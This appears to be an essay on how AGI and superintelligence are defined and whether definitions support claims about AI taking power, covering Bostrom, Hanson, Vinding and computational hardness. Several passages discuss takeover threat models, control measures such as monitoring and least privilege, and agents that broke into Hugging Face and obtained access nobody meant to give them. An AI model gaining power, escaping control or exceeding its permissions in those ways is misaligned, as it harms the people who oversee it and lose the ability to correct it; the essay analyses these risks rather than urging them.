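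Another theorem concerns how small a change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system. Suppose a definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, and a system fails on 2%. If a task that it always fails replaces 5% of the mix, its failure rate becomes 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%, and it no longer qualifies. Majumdar calls the necessary changes "arbitrarily small", but that overstates the result, because the proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. Small changes can't disqualify a system whose failure rate is well below the limit. Replacing 3% of the mix, for example, adds at most three percentage points to the failure rate, so this system would still pass.

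Majumdar also gives a formula for how misleading a sample of practice tasks can be. If a system learns from $n$ tasks and scores between 0 and 1 on each, its average on those tasks differs from its true average, in expectation, by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

where $I$ is the amount of information the system has absorbed about those particular tasks. With $I = 2$, the limit is 0.2 for 100 tasks and 0.02 for 10,000. Majumdar presents this as a limit on how far skills can transfer, and concludes that practice results are poor evidence of broad ability when $I$ is small. That seems backwards. The formula limits the error in measuring ability, and a smaller $I$ makes the error smaller.

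For a finite list of tasks, Majumdar proves that a system's average under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst task. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so a system that meets the threshold on every task will meet it however often each task comes up. For such a system, the theorem implies nearly the opposite of its title, "No Distribution-Independent AGI". This is the reply to Kelly in a different form.

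The paper's last main result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI without error, whether an outsider or the system itself carries it out. The result relies on arguments like Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Majumdar infers that an AI can't safely improve itself by checking that each new version is still AGI. But Rice's theorem also applies to the property of sorting every list correctly, and programmers have proved that many particular sorting programs have that property. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but not verification of one system on a stated set of tasks.

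Majumdar is right that generality is relative to tasks and resources, which are two of the things any definition has to specify. But generality can still be real, just as a watch can be water-resistant even though it resists water only to a certain depth. A definition can state the tasks and resources, as manufacturers print the depth on the back of the watch.

### Who gains from a definition

People don't always want to specify what the terms mean, because some of them benefit from a particular answer. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Huang's announcement is easy to criticize on these grounds, because his company made the more than 100,000 chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and 400,000 more were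 on the way, according to Revell. TechSpot made the same criticism in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a deeper explanation, based on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's account of "essentially contested concepts". These are terms from politics, art and morality that describe and judge at the same time. Calling something art, for example, usually means praising it, so two critics can know all the facts about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art. If AGI is such a concept, better evidence about AI systems won't end the argument over its definition.

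The paper claims only that "intelligence" meets some of Gallie's criteria. The word is a term of praise, it covers many things, and rivals know that its meaning is disputed and use this to their advantage. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example, and the paper leaves open whether they do. Human beings are the obvious candidate. The San Diego researchers treat them as the model of general intelligence, but Gopnik and LeCun deny that human intelligence is general.

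The paper shows how much depends on the definition by examining the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the systems qualified only under a definition based on task performance, not under those based on levels of ability, psychological tests or efficient learning. Economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and those who reject the idea of AGI refused to give an answer. The claim sounds impressive because the phrase "well-educated adult" comes from a demanding set of tests, but it doesn't require a system to pass them. One person did all the scoring, and the ARC-AGI-3 results of late 2026 might change the answer on efficient learning.

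A financial interest doesn't make a definition wrong. Huang sells chips, but AGI might still have arrived. The paper accepts this, but compares definitions written by interested parties to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which people would distrust even if it were technically sound. It recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who decides whether a system meets it, who checks that decision and who may change the definition later. Publishing the test before the result is known also helps. Hendrycks and colleagues did roughly this, and anyone can now apply their tests to a newer model, whether or not the result suits its developer.

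Gallie's idea probably explains the arguments about borderline systems better than it predicts the future. Musser recalls that researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after every advance, such as victory at chess or Go, to keep the two apart, while the leading companies now try to erase it. Both habits depend on a boundary that somebody can move. If a machine outperformed every person at every task, including learning new ones, nobody could move the boundary any further under a definition based only on what a system can do. Maudlin and Vannacci could still deny that the machine was intelligent, but they would be disagreeing about its nature rather than its abilities.

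### Milestones in place of the word

Toner's own remedy is to stop using "AGI". She thinks it should have gone as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but not human-level in most ways. People use the word mainly to predict that everything will change at some point, or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For the first use, she suggests naming the milestone that would cause the change:

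| Milestone | Why it might matter |
|---|---|
| AI research and development with no human workers | AI could improve itself faster and faster |
| AI as adaptable as people | People could lose their jobs and find no new ones |
| AI that needs nobody to supply its energy, chips or anything else | It could dispense with people |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | People would have to treat it very differently |

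Some of these milestones are no clearer than the term they replace. "As adaptable as people" is close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, and philosophers were arguing about consciousness long before anyone argued about AGI. But each milestone comes with a reason for caring about it, which helps with borderline cases. Suppose AI does 95% of the work of AI research almost instantly, while people do the other 5% at their usual speed. Research can then go at most 20 times as fast as before. At 99%, the limit is 100 times. Someone worried about runaway progress can ask whether a twentyfold speedup is enough to cause it, without deciding whether 95% counts as "fully automated".

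For the second use, Toner would say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence" for short. She admits that superintelligence is also a fuzzy cloud, but thinks it is still far enough away to point at, as AGI was 20 years ago. One of her readers replied that people had already begun to stretch that word too. In September the White House decided to call all AI "Super Intelligence", which suggests the reader was right.

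### When vagueness weakens an argument about risk

An argument fails if a word changes its meaning partway through. Suppose somebody argues that AGI has arrived or soon will, that AGI would put most people out of work, and that most people will therefore soon be out of work. The table shows both premises under three definitions of AGI.

| What "AGI" means | Has it arrived by December 2026? | Would it put most people out of work? |
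|---|---|---|
| The broad competence of an individual person (Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues) | Yes, according to them | It hasn't so far |
| Full marks in ten mental domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | Perhaps, if most work were done at a desk |
| Outperforming people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not | Probably, if it were also cheaper than people |

The argument is persuasive only if its first premise comes from the top row and its second from the bottom row. Anyone can check this by replacing the vague word with each reasonable definition in turn. The vagueness is harmless if the argument works with every definition. If the argument never works with the same definition in both premises, making the word more precise would expose the mistake but not fix it.

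Vagueness is also a problem when the conclusion depends on an exact threshold. Imagine that each generation of AI designs the next, and that each improvement is 0.9 times as large as the one before. The improvements will never add up to more than ten times the first. If each is 1.1 times as large, the total grows without limit, and after 50 generations it is more than 1,100 times the first improvement. Describing an AI as "roughly human-level" doesn't establish whether this ratio is above or below 1, so someone who predicts an explosion from the arrival of AGI needs separate evidence about the ratio.

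Many arguments about risk don't need the term "AGI". If an AI system can find and exploit flaws in widely used software without help, somebody could use it to shut down a hospital, whether or not the system can do most other things people can. "Widely used" is vague too, but the danger comes in degrees, so a system that can break into somewhat fewer programs is somewhat less dangerous. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had settled whether they were AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that society should agree on a definition before making rules that depend on one, but it accepts that research on how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can go ahead without the label.

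Reassuring arguments can have the same fault as alarming ones. A government might decide that strict rules can wait until AGI arrives, because today's systems still fail at things any adult can do. But a system with uneven abilities can become dangerous long before it overcomes the last of these weaknesses. The government would do better to name the abilities that worry it and test for those than to wait for AGI.

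## The objection that the definitions invite overstated conclusions

A definition can be clear and still mislead people who read more into it than it contains. Critics accuse writers on superintelligence of relying on an argument like this:

- A superintelligence, by definition, outperforms people in virtually all domains.
- Inventing technology and gaining power are two of those domains.
- A superintelligence could therefore do nearly anything, including overpower humanity.

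Few people state the whole argument this bluntly, but parts of it are common. Good concluded from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, as quoted in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. *The Power of Intelligence* observes that people often assume without argument that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded.

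### What follows from the definition alone

Defining a superintelligence doesn't show that anyone will ever build one. Econlib makes this point about minds that keep making themselves smarter, arguing that we can imagine them but that observation is a better way to learn about the world. Since Good wrote, AI systems have proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, but nobody has observed a machine that beats people in virtually all domains. The argument therefore has to be about what such a machine could do if it existed, and most people who use it probably mean it that way.

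"Virtually all" also allows exceptions. If a list has 50 domains and a machine can fail at two and still meet the definition, those two could be inventing technology and gaining power. A machine that was better than people at strategy, persuasion and engineering would probably be better at gaining power too, but that inference relies on a claim about how abilities are related, which isn't part of the definition.

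The step from "better than people" to "nearly anything" is much worse. "Better than people" only compares a machine with people, and in some domains people can do very little. For example, nobody knows how to stop ageing. If the best human researchers could add one month to people's lives and a machine could add ten, the machine would be ten times as good as the researchers, but people would still die of old age.

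Without these mistakes, the argument shows only that a superintelligence would be better than people at gaining power, if the definition covers that skill. That is still alarming, but whether the definition covers it is disputed.

### Cognitive ability and power

Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, but gaining power also takes money, equipment and other people's cooperation. Critics say the argument from superintelligence to power uses "intelligence" in two senses, meaning cognitive ability in the definition and the ability to achieve goals in the conclusion.

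Magnus Vinding, who regards the brain as only one of the tools people use to achieve their goals, raises this objection in the book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024) and in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, a reply to two critics. In the reply, Vinding even suggests that the world's GDP is a better guide than IQ to how well a randomly chosen person can achieve a wide variety of goals. This is plausible, since an ordinary passenger today can cross the Atlantic in a day, which Isaac Newton couldn't have done.

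Vinding's other example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who was a genius but reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union immediately. Vinding doubts that putting von Neumann in charge would have been a good way to take over the world, and suggests looking at successful politicians instead. The example is less persuasive than it seems. It shows that mathematical genius doesn't bring power, but political judgement is also largely a mental skill, so a superintelligence would have to be better than people at that too.

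Some definitions avoid the equivocation by including power, such as the MIRI definition that covers economic and military capacities. But then nobody could call a machine superintelligent until it had those capacities, so the conclusion that a superintelligent machine would be powerful would be true by definition.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they say that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have confused the debate, and they separate capability from power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. Velikov's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists the means of control they have in mind, including audits, monitoring,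 automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", giving a program only the permissions it needs for its task.

They are right that a capable system has no power if nobody connects it to anything. But companies have commercial reasons to connect it, because an assistant that can't send an email or make a payment is less useful. Permissions also don't always hold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got access that nobody had meant to give them, so in that case capability did produce a little power, though people found out and could respond. oliviahelens suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the distinction is sound.

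### Three meanings in one book

The most detailed version of the charge is against Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), the book uses "intelligence" for three different things: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks people can do, a single quantity of general mental effectiveness, and skill at prediction and planning. The critique then rates how likely four of Bostrom's claims are under each meaning:

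| Claim | All human mental tasks | A single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI quickly goes from human level to far beyond it | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It acquires every "superpower", such as hacking and social manipulation | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It could have an absurd goal, such as making paperclips | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
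| It never changes its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four claims likely, so if these ratings are right, Bostrom's case works only by switching columns.

Some of the ratings are doubtful, though. The critique calls a quick rise "highly unlikely" under the broad meaning because a collection of separate abilities contains no single variable that could drive its own growth. But separate abilities can grow by improving each other. Suppose an AI has two skills, writing software and designing chips, and in each round each skill improves by a tenth of the other's current level. If both start at 1, both reach about 2.6 after ten rounds and 117 after fifty. One commenter on the critique made the same point without the numbers. A real system could still stop improving if some other necessary skill didn't improve, but whether that would happen depends on the facts about AI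 research rather than the number of variables.

The rating for absurd goals is also questionable. According to the critique, a machine able to ponder moral dilemmas and write poetry would surely question a goal like making paperclips. The same commenter replied that some famous intellectuals have understood literature and moral philosophy deeply and still had terrible aims. A machine could think about its goals without being moved to change them, and definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals don't specify which goals.

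If both replies are right, Bostrom can use the broad meaning throughout. But his argument then requires a machine with nearly every human mental ability, which is harder to build than one that merely plans well. The critique is right that he must keep to one meaning for the whole argument, but that doesn't seem to defeat the argument.

### Intelligence as "betterness"

Robin Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is now used so broadly that it means being better at everything. In *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compared a comprehensive theory of intelligence to a comprehensive theory of "betterness". He thought such theories could exist but were "unlikely to add great power". We would be suspicious if somebody promised to discover what makes things better in general, and then to use that discovery to get better at making such discoveries. Hanson thinks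 we should be equally suspicious of the idea that a machine could find out how to be more intelligent in general.

One commenter called the comparison ridiculous, arguing that no single change could improve a cup of tea, a car and a girlfriend because nothing connects them, but that mental abilities might well share a mechanism.

Hanson gave a fuller answer in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, published on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that "intelligence" is only the name we give to doing many mental tasks well by using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He compared it to industry, which needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Somebody in the year 1000 who heard that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

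Even Hanson's opponents accept part of this. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* warns that any figure for the "overall intelligence" of Deep Blue or Google Maps would hide important skills and weaknesses.

Progress in AI since 2014 has weakened the rest of Hanson's argument. Larger models trained on more text got better at translation, mathematics and programming more or less together, which looks a lot like improving many abilities in one place. Hanson also wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now seems far too slow. But the improvement took vast amounts of hardware and the work of thousands of people, and it left gaps that developers have had to fill one by one. So intelligence doesn't seem as scattered as betterness, but it hasn't turned out to be a single discovery that somebody could make in a basement.

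### Whether companies are already superintelligent

Some critics accept the definition and argue that superintelligence is already familiar. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that superhuman intelligences are all around us, as people working together with computers. Naam's main example is Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, which then make better computers for designing the next ones. Intel didn't take over the world, and Naam pointed out that as Intel and Google grew, their percentage growth slowed. Intel later lost its lead in making the most advanced chips, which one would not expect of a runaway self-improver.

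The economist Glen Weyl says superintelligence has existed for thousands of years and suggests thinking of it as a collective system that regulates itself, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

Bostrom's definitions don't count existing companies as superintelligences, so Naam and Weyl are using the word in a different sense. Their sense isn't very reassuring either, because if organisations count, then superintelligences have overpowered people many times, as when states conquered societies that were less well organised or armed.

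Naam's point doesn't depend on the word, however. A system can help to improve itself for decades without explosive growth. Yudkowsky's answer, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), is to distinguish weak from strong recursion. Suppose a new tool makes one part of a team's work 50% more productive. If that part accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team gets only 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the team gets 25% better. Intel's loop was weak because its chips sped up the calculations but not the engineers' thinking. A computer that made researchers think twice as fast would have a much bigger effect.

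Yudkowsky gave the same explanation for the disappointing record of Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to use computer tools to build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky argued that copying and pasting saved the team some typing, but the hard part was coming up with ideas.

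Hanson replied that economies are full of feedback loops like this. For instance, a larger population produces more inventions, which support an even larger population. Yet growth has sharply accelerated only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Vinding adds that a million times as many programmers would soon run short of chips and electricity.

An AI that does AI research is a clear case of strong recursion, so Naam's example of Intel is a poor guide to what it would do. But chip factories and power stations remain outside the loop and could slow it a great deal. The Intel example shows that self-improvement can fizzle out, so an explosion doesn't follow from the definition, but it doesn't show that this loop would fizzle out.

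### Limits on any mind

Some limits apply to every possible mind. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they group these limits under six headings. Most of the examples in the table are not from their paper.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 0.04 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth |
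| Real time | Finding out whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years, unless somebody can simulate the patients accurately |
| Moving matter | Building a factory takes time, energy and materials, however good the plans are |
| Observation | Nobody can measure anything with perfect precision, so some predictions go wrong |
| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps to solve exactly |
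| Logic | No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop |

Some of these physical limits are far above the estimated processing rate of the human brain. Bremermann's limit, which follows from quantum mechanics and relativity, allows a kilogram of matter to process about 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Estimates for the brain vary widely, but a common one is around 10¹⁵ operations per second.

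Bremermann's limit still rules out brute force. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that limit for as long as the Earth has existed, would process about 10⁹² bits. That isn't enough to try every setting of 310 on–off switches, and Ashby's problem with 1,000 linked components has vastly more possibilities.

Limits on observation may matter sooner. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as precisely then extends a useful forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely extends it by only about 20 days. A superintelligence could probably forecast better than we can, but it couldn't say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year. The same may be true of wars and elections, which a machine trying to gain power would benefit from predicting.

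These limits show that a superintelligence couldn't do literally anything, but little else. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from their list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. The need for slow experiments is probably the most useful item on the list, because it casts doubt on stories in which a machine invents several new technologies over a weekend.

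### Reasoning from hard problems

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, wants to base the whole discussion on one of these limits. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) complains that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate its limits, so arguments about superintelligence are a matter of "vibes". That is a little unfair, since people have proved theorems about the Legg–Hutter score. But the complaint has some merit, because one of those theorems led Leike and Hutter to call the score entirely subjective.

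Computational hardness, by contrast, has an exact meaning. Suppose somebody has to choose which of 60 objects to pack in a bag so that their total value is as high as possible within a weight limit. There are about 10¹⁸ combinations, and each extra object doubles the number. Checking that a proposed selection fits the limit and reaches a given value is easy, but nobody knows a method of finding the best selection that stays fast as the number of objects grows. Thousands of practical problems are like this, including planning the shortest route through a list of cities. Computer scientists call them NP-complete, and have proved that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether a fast method exists for these problems is the open question known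 as P versus NP.

Adams points out that if no fast method exists for solving a problem, being cleverer doesn't help. He therefore suggests building barriers for AI from hard problems, just as cryptographers design codes that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem. He wants an argument at least as rigorous as complexity theory before considering measures such as nationalising the industry.

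One difficulty is that mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that NP-complete problems are hard, as Adams acknowledges. They have proved that a fast method for any one of these problems would give fast methods for all of them. Much of the evidence that the problems are hard is that clever people have looked for fast methods for decades and failed. Their failure is weaker evidence about what a much cleverer machine would find.

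Events since Adams wrote in April 2026 make this worry less abstract. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a set is satisfied. In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The table shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Its three growth rates are invented, and the middle one is not that of the actual algorithms. The times are for a computer that takes 10¹⁸ steps per second.

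| Steps needed for *n* variables | 2,500 variables | 10,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | Almost no time | A millionth of a second |
| 2 to the power √*n* | A thousandth of a second | 40,000 years |
| 2 to the power *n*/10 | 6 × 10⁴⁹ years | 3 × 10²⁷⁵ years |

The hypothesis ruled out the top two rows. Its refutation means that something faster than the bottom row is possible. It may still be impractical, because an algorithm can have a good growth rate and be far too slow on problems of any realistic size. If P and NP differ, as most experts believe, only the top row and others like it are impossible. Many results showing that a problem can't be solved any faster assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer support that conclusion.

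Adams's argument survives because it didn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was a riskier assumption than his, since it implies that P and NP differ and much else. But a limit on what AI can do is only as reliable as the unproved assumptions behind it. Anyone who used the hypothesis to set such a limit in the spring was relying on a false claim, and AI had proved it false by the autumn.

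Even proven hardness may offer less protection than Adams hopes. Genewein and colleagues note that these limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions can be good enough in practice. For example, predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in standard simplified models, but AlphaFold does very well on real proteins. A hard problem also works as a barrier only if it can't be bypassed, as when a thief persuades an employee to reveal a password instead of breaking the code.

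### An advantage over opponents

Playing perfect chess on arbitrarily large boards provably takes exponential time, whether or not P equals NP. Stockfish still beats the best human players, because they face the same difficulty and cope with it much less well. To overpower people, an AI likewise only needs to be better than they are at the things that decide the contest, and limits that apply equally to both sides don't prevent that.

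The advantage needn't be large if the contest is long. A player with a 55% chance of winning each independent round has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Real struggles for power aren't a series of independent rounds, and the weaker side can often change the rules.

*The Futility of Intelligence* objects that calling a machine's advantage "intelligence" predicts nothing about what it will do. That isn't quite true, because someone who plays the chess engine Stockfish can predict that it will win, even without knowing its next move. But this prediction rests on millions of earlier games, and there is no such record for machines trying to overpower societies.

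The need for tools, which Vinding emphasises, is also less of an obstacle than it first appears, because a mind can acquire tools by thinking and communicating. It can earn money, hire people, persuade them or break into their computers. A person who is paralysed from the neck down can run a company by giving instructions. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* treats intelligence as a resource and calls what it buys "implementation capacity", the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems on a large scale. (It also argues that whether an AI would *want* to seize power depends on how people design it, which is a separate question from whether it could.)

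Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. There is no reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had steel, horses and guns, and smallpox killed a large part of the city's population, which supports Vinding's argument. But local allies made up most of the army that took the city, and Cortés had won them over largely by talking to them and exploiting their grievances, which supports the reply to Vinding.

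One of Vinding's critics argued that tools amplify a small advantage in intelligence, so an AI could take over more easily in a technologically advanced society. Vinding answered that an advanced society also has more capable defenders, more technology for the AI to master and a better understanding of the risks. Both effects are real, and which is larger probably depends on the technology. Networked machinery helps an attacker who can break into it, but software that finds security flaws for attackers can also help defenders fix them.

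Bostrom argues separately that intelligence would lead to power, rather than relying on the definition, though one can dispute his argument. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, he describes six "superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. He then argues that a machine with these abilities would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no one on Earth could stop it doing as it pleased. He thinks the first project to reach superintelligence might get so far ahead that a rival a few months behind would never catch up.

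Hanson rejects the scenario in which a small project overtakes the world, which he says looks like "a super-villain comic book plot". The project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and he sees no reason why it should, because the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes 15 reasons he gives, including that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

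A reader of Hanson's 2014 post replied that big changes often come from asking a new question about existing resources. Once Ignaz Semmelweis realised that doctors were infecting their patients, handwashing was enough to cut deaths. Malcolm McLean reorganised world trade around the shipping container. The reader thought an AI could bring about changes like these within weeks. But most of Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his idea for years, and containers took decades to spread. The examples show that an insight can have large effects without new resources, but also that people may be slow to act on it.

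So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected than as Bostrom did. Several large companies are at a similar level, and when one finds an improvement, the others usually match it within months. That makes it less likely that a single machine will overpower everyone. But as Yudkowsky remarked at the end of a 2011 debate with Hanson, even if no single project pulls ahead, all of them could still leave people with biological brains behind.

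### Setting the bar too high

The opposite mistake is to define superintelligence so strictly that no real machine could qualify, and then conclude that there is nothing to worry about. If "superintelligence" means a mind that can do anything, the limits of physics rule it out, but that doesn't show that no machine could be much better than people at running companies or fighting wars.

Calling the concept incoherent doesn't help either. Velikov's summary attributes this view to Narayanan and Kapoor, and Adams says something similar about intelligence. But hydrogen bombs would be just as destructive if nobody could agree on what a "superweapon" was. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise that the danger doesn't depend on the definition, since they go on to discuss accidents, arms races and misuse without relying on the disputed term.

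Less extreme definitions can also leave out machines that matter. One of the "savant" systems that Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss could do great harm if it were brilliant at breaking into computers, however bad it was at everything else.

Genewein and colleagues mention a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks but never exceeds them. They would place it between AGI and superintelligence, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would exclude it because it doesn't greatly outperform those experts. But a company that ran a million copies of it would have as many expert lawyers, engineers and programmers as a large country, and the copies could all work day and night.
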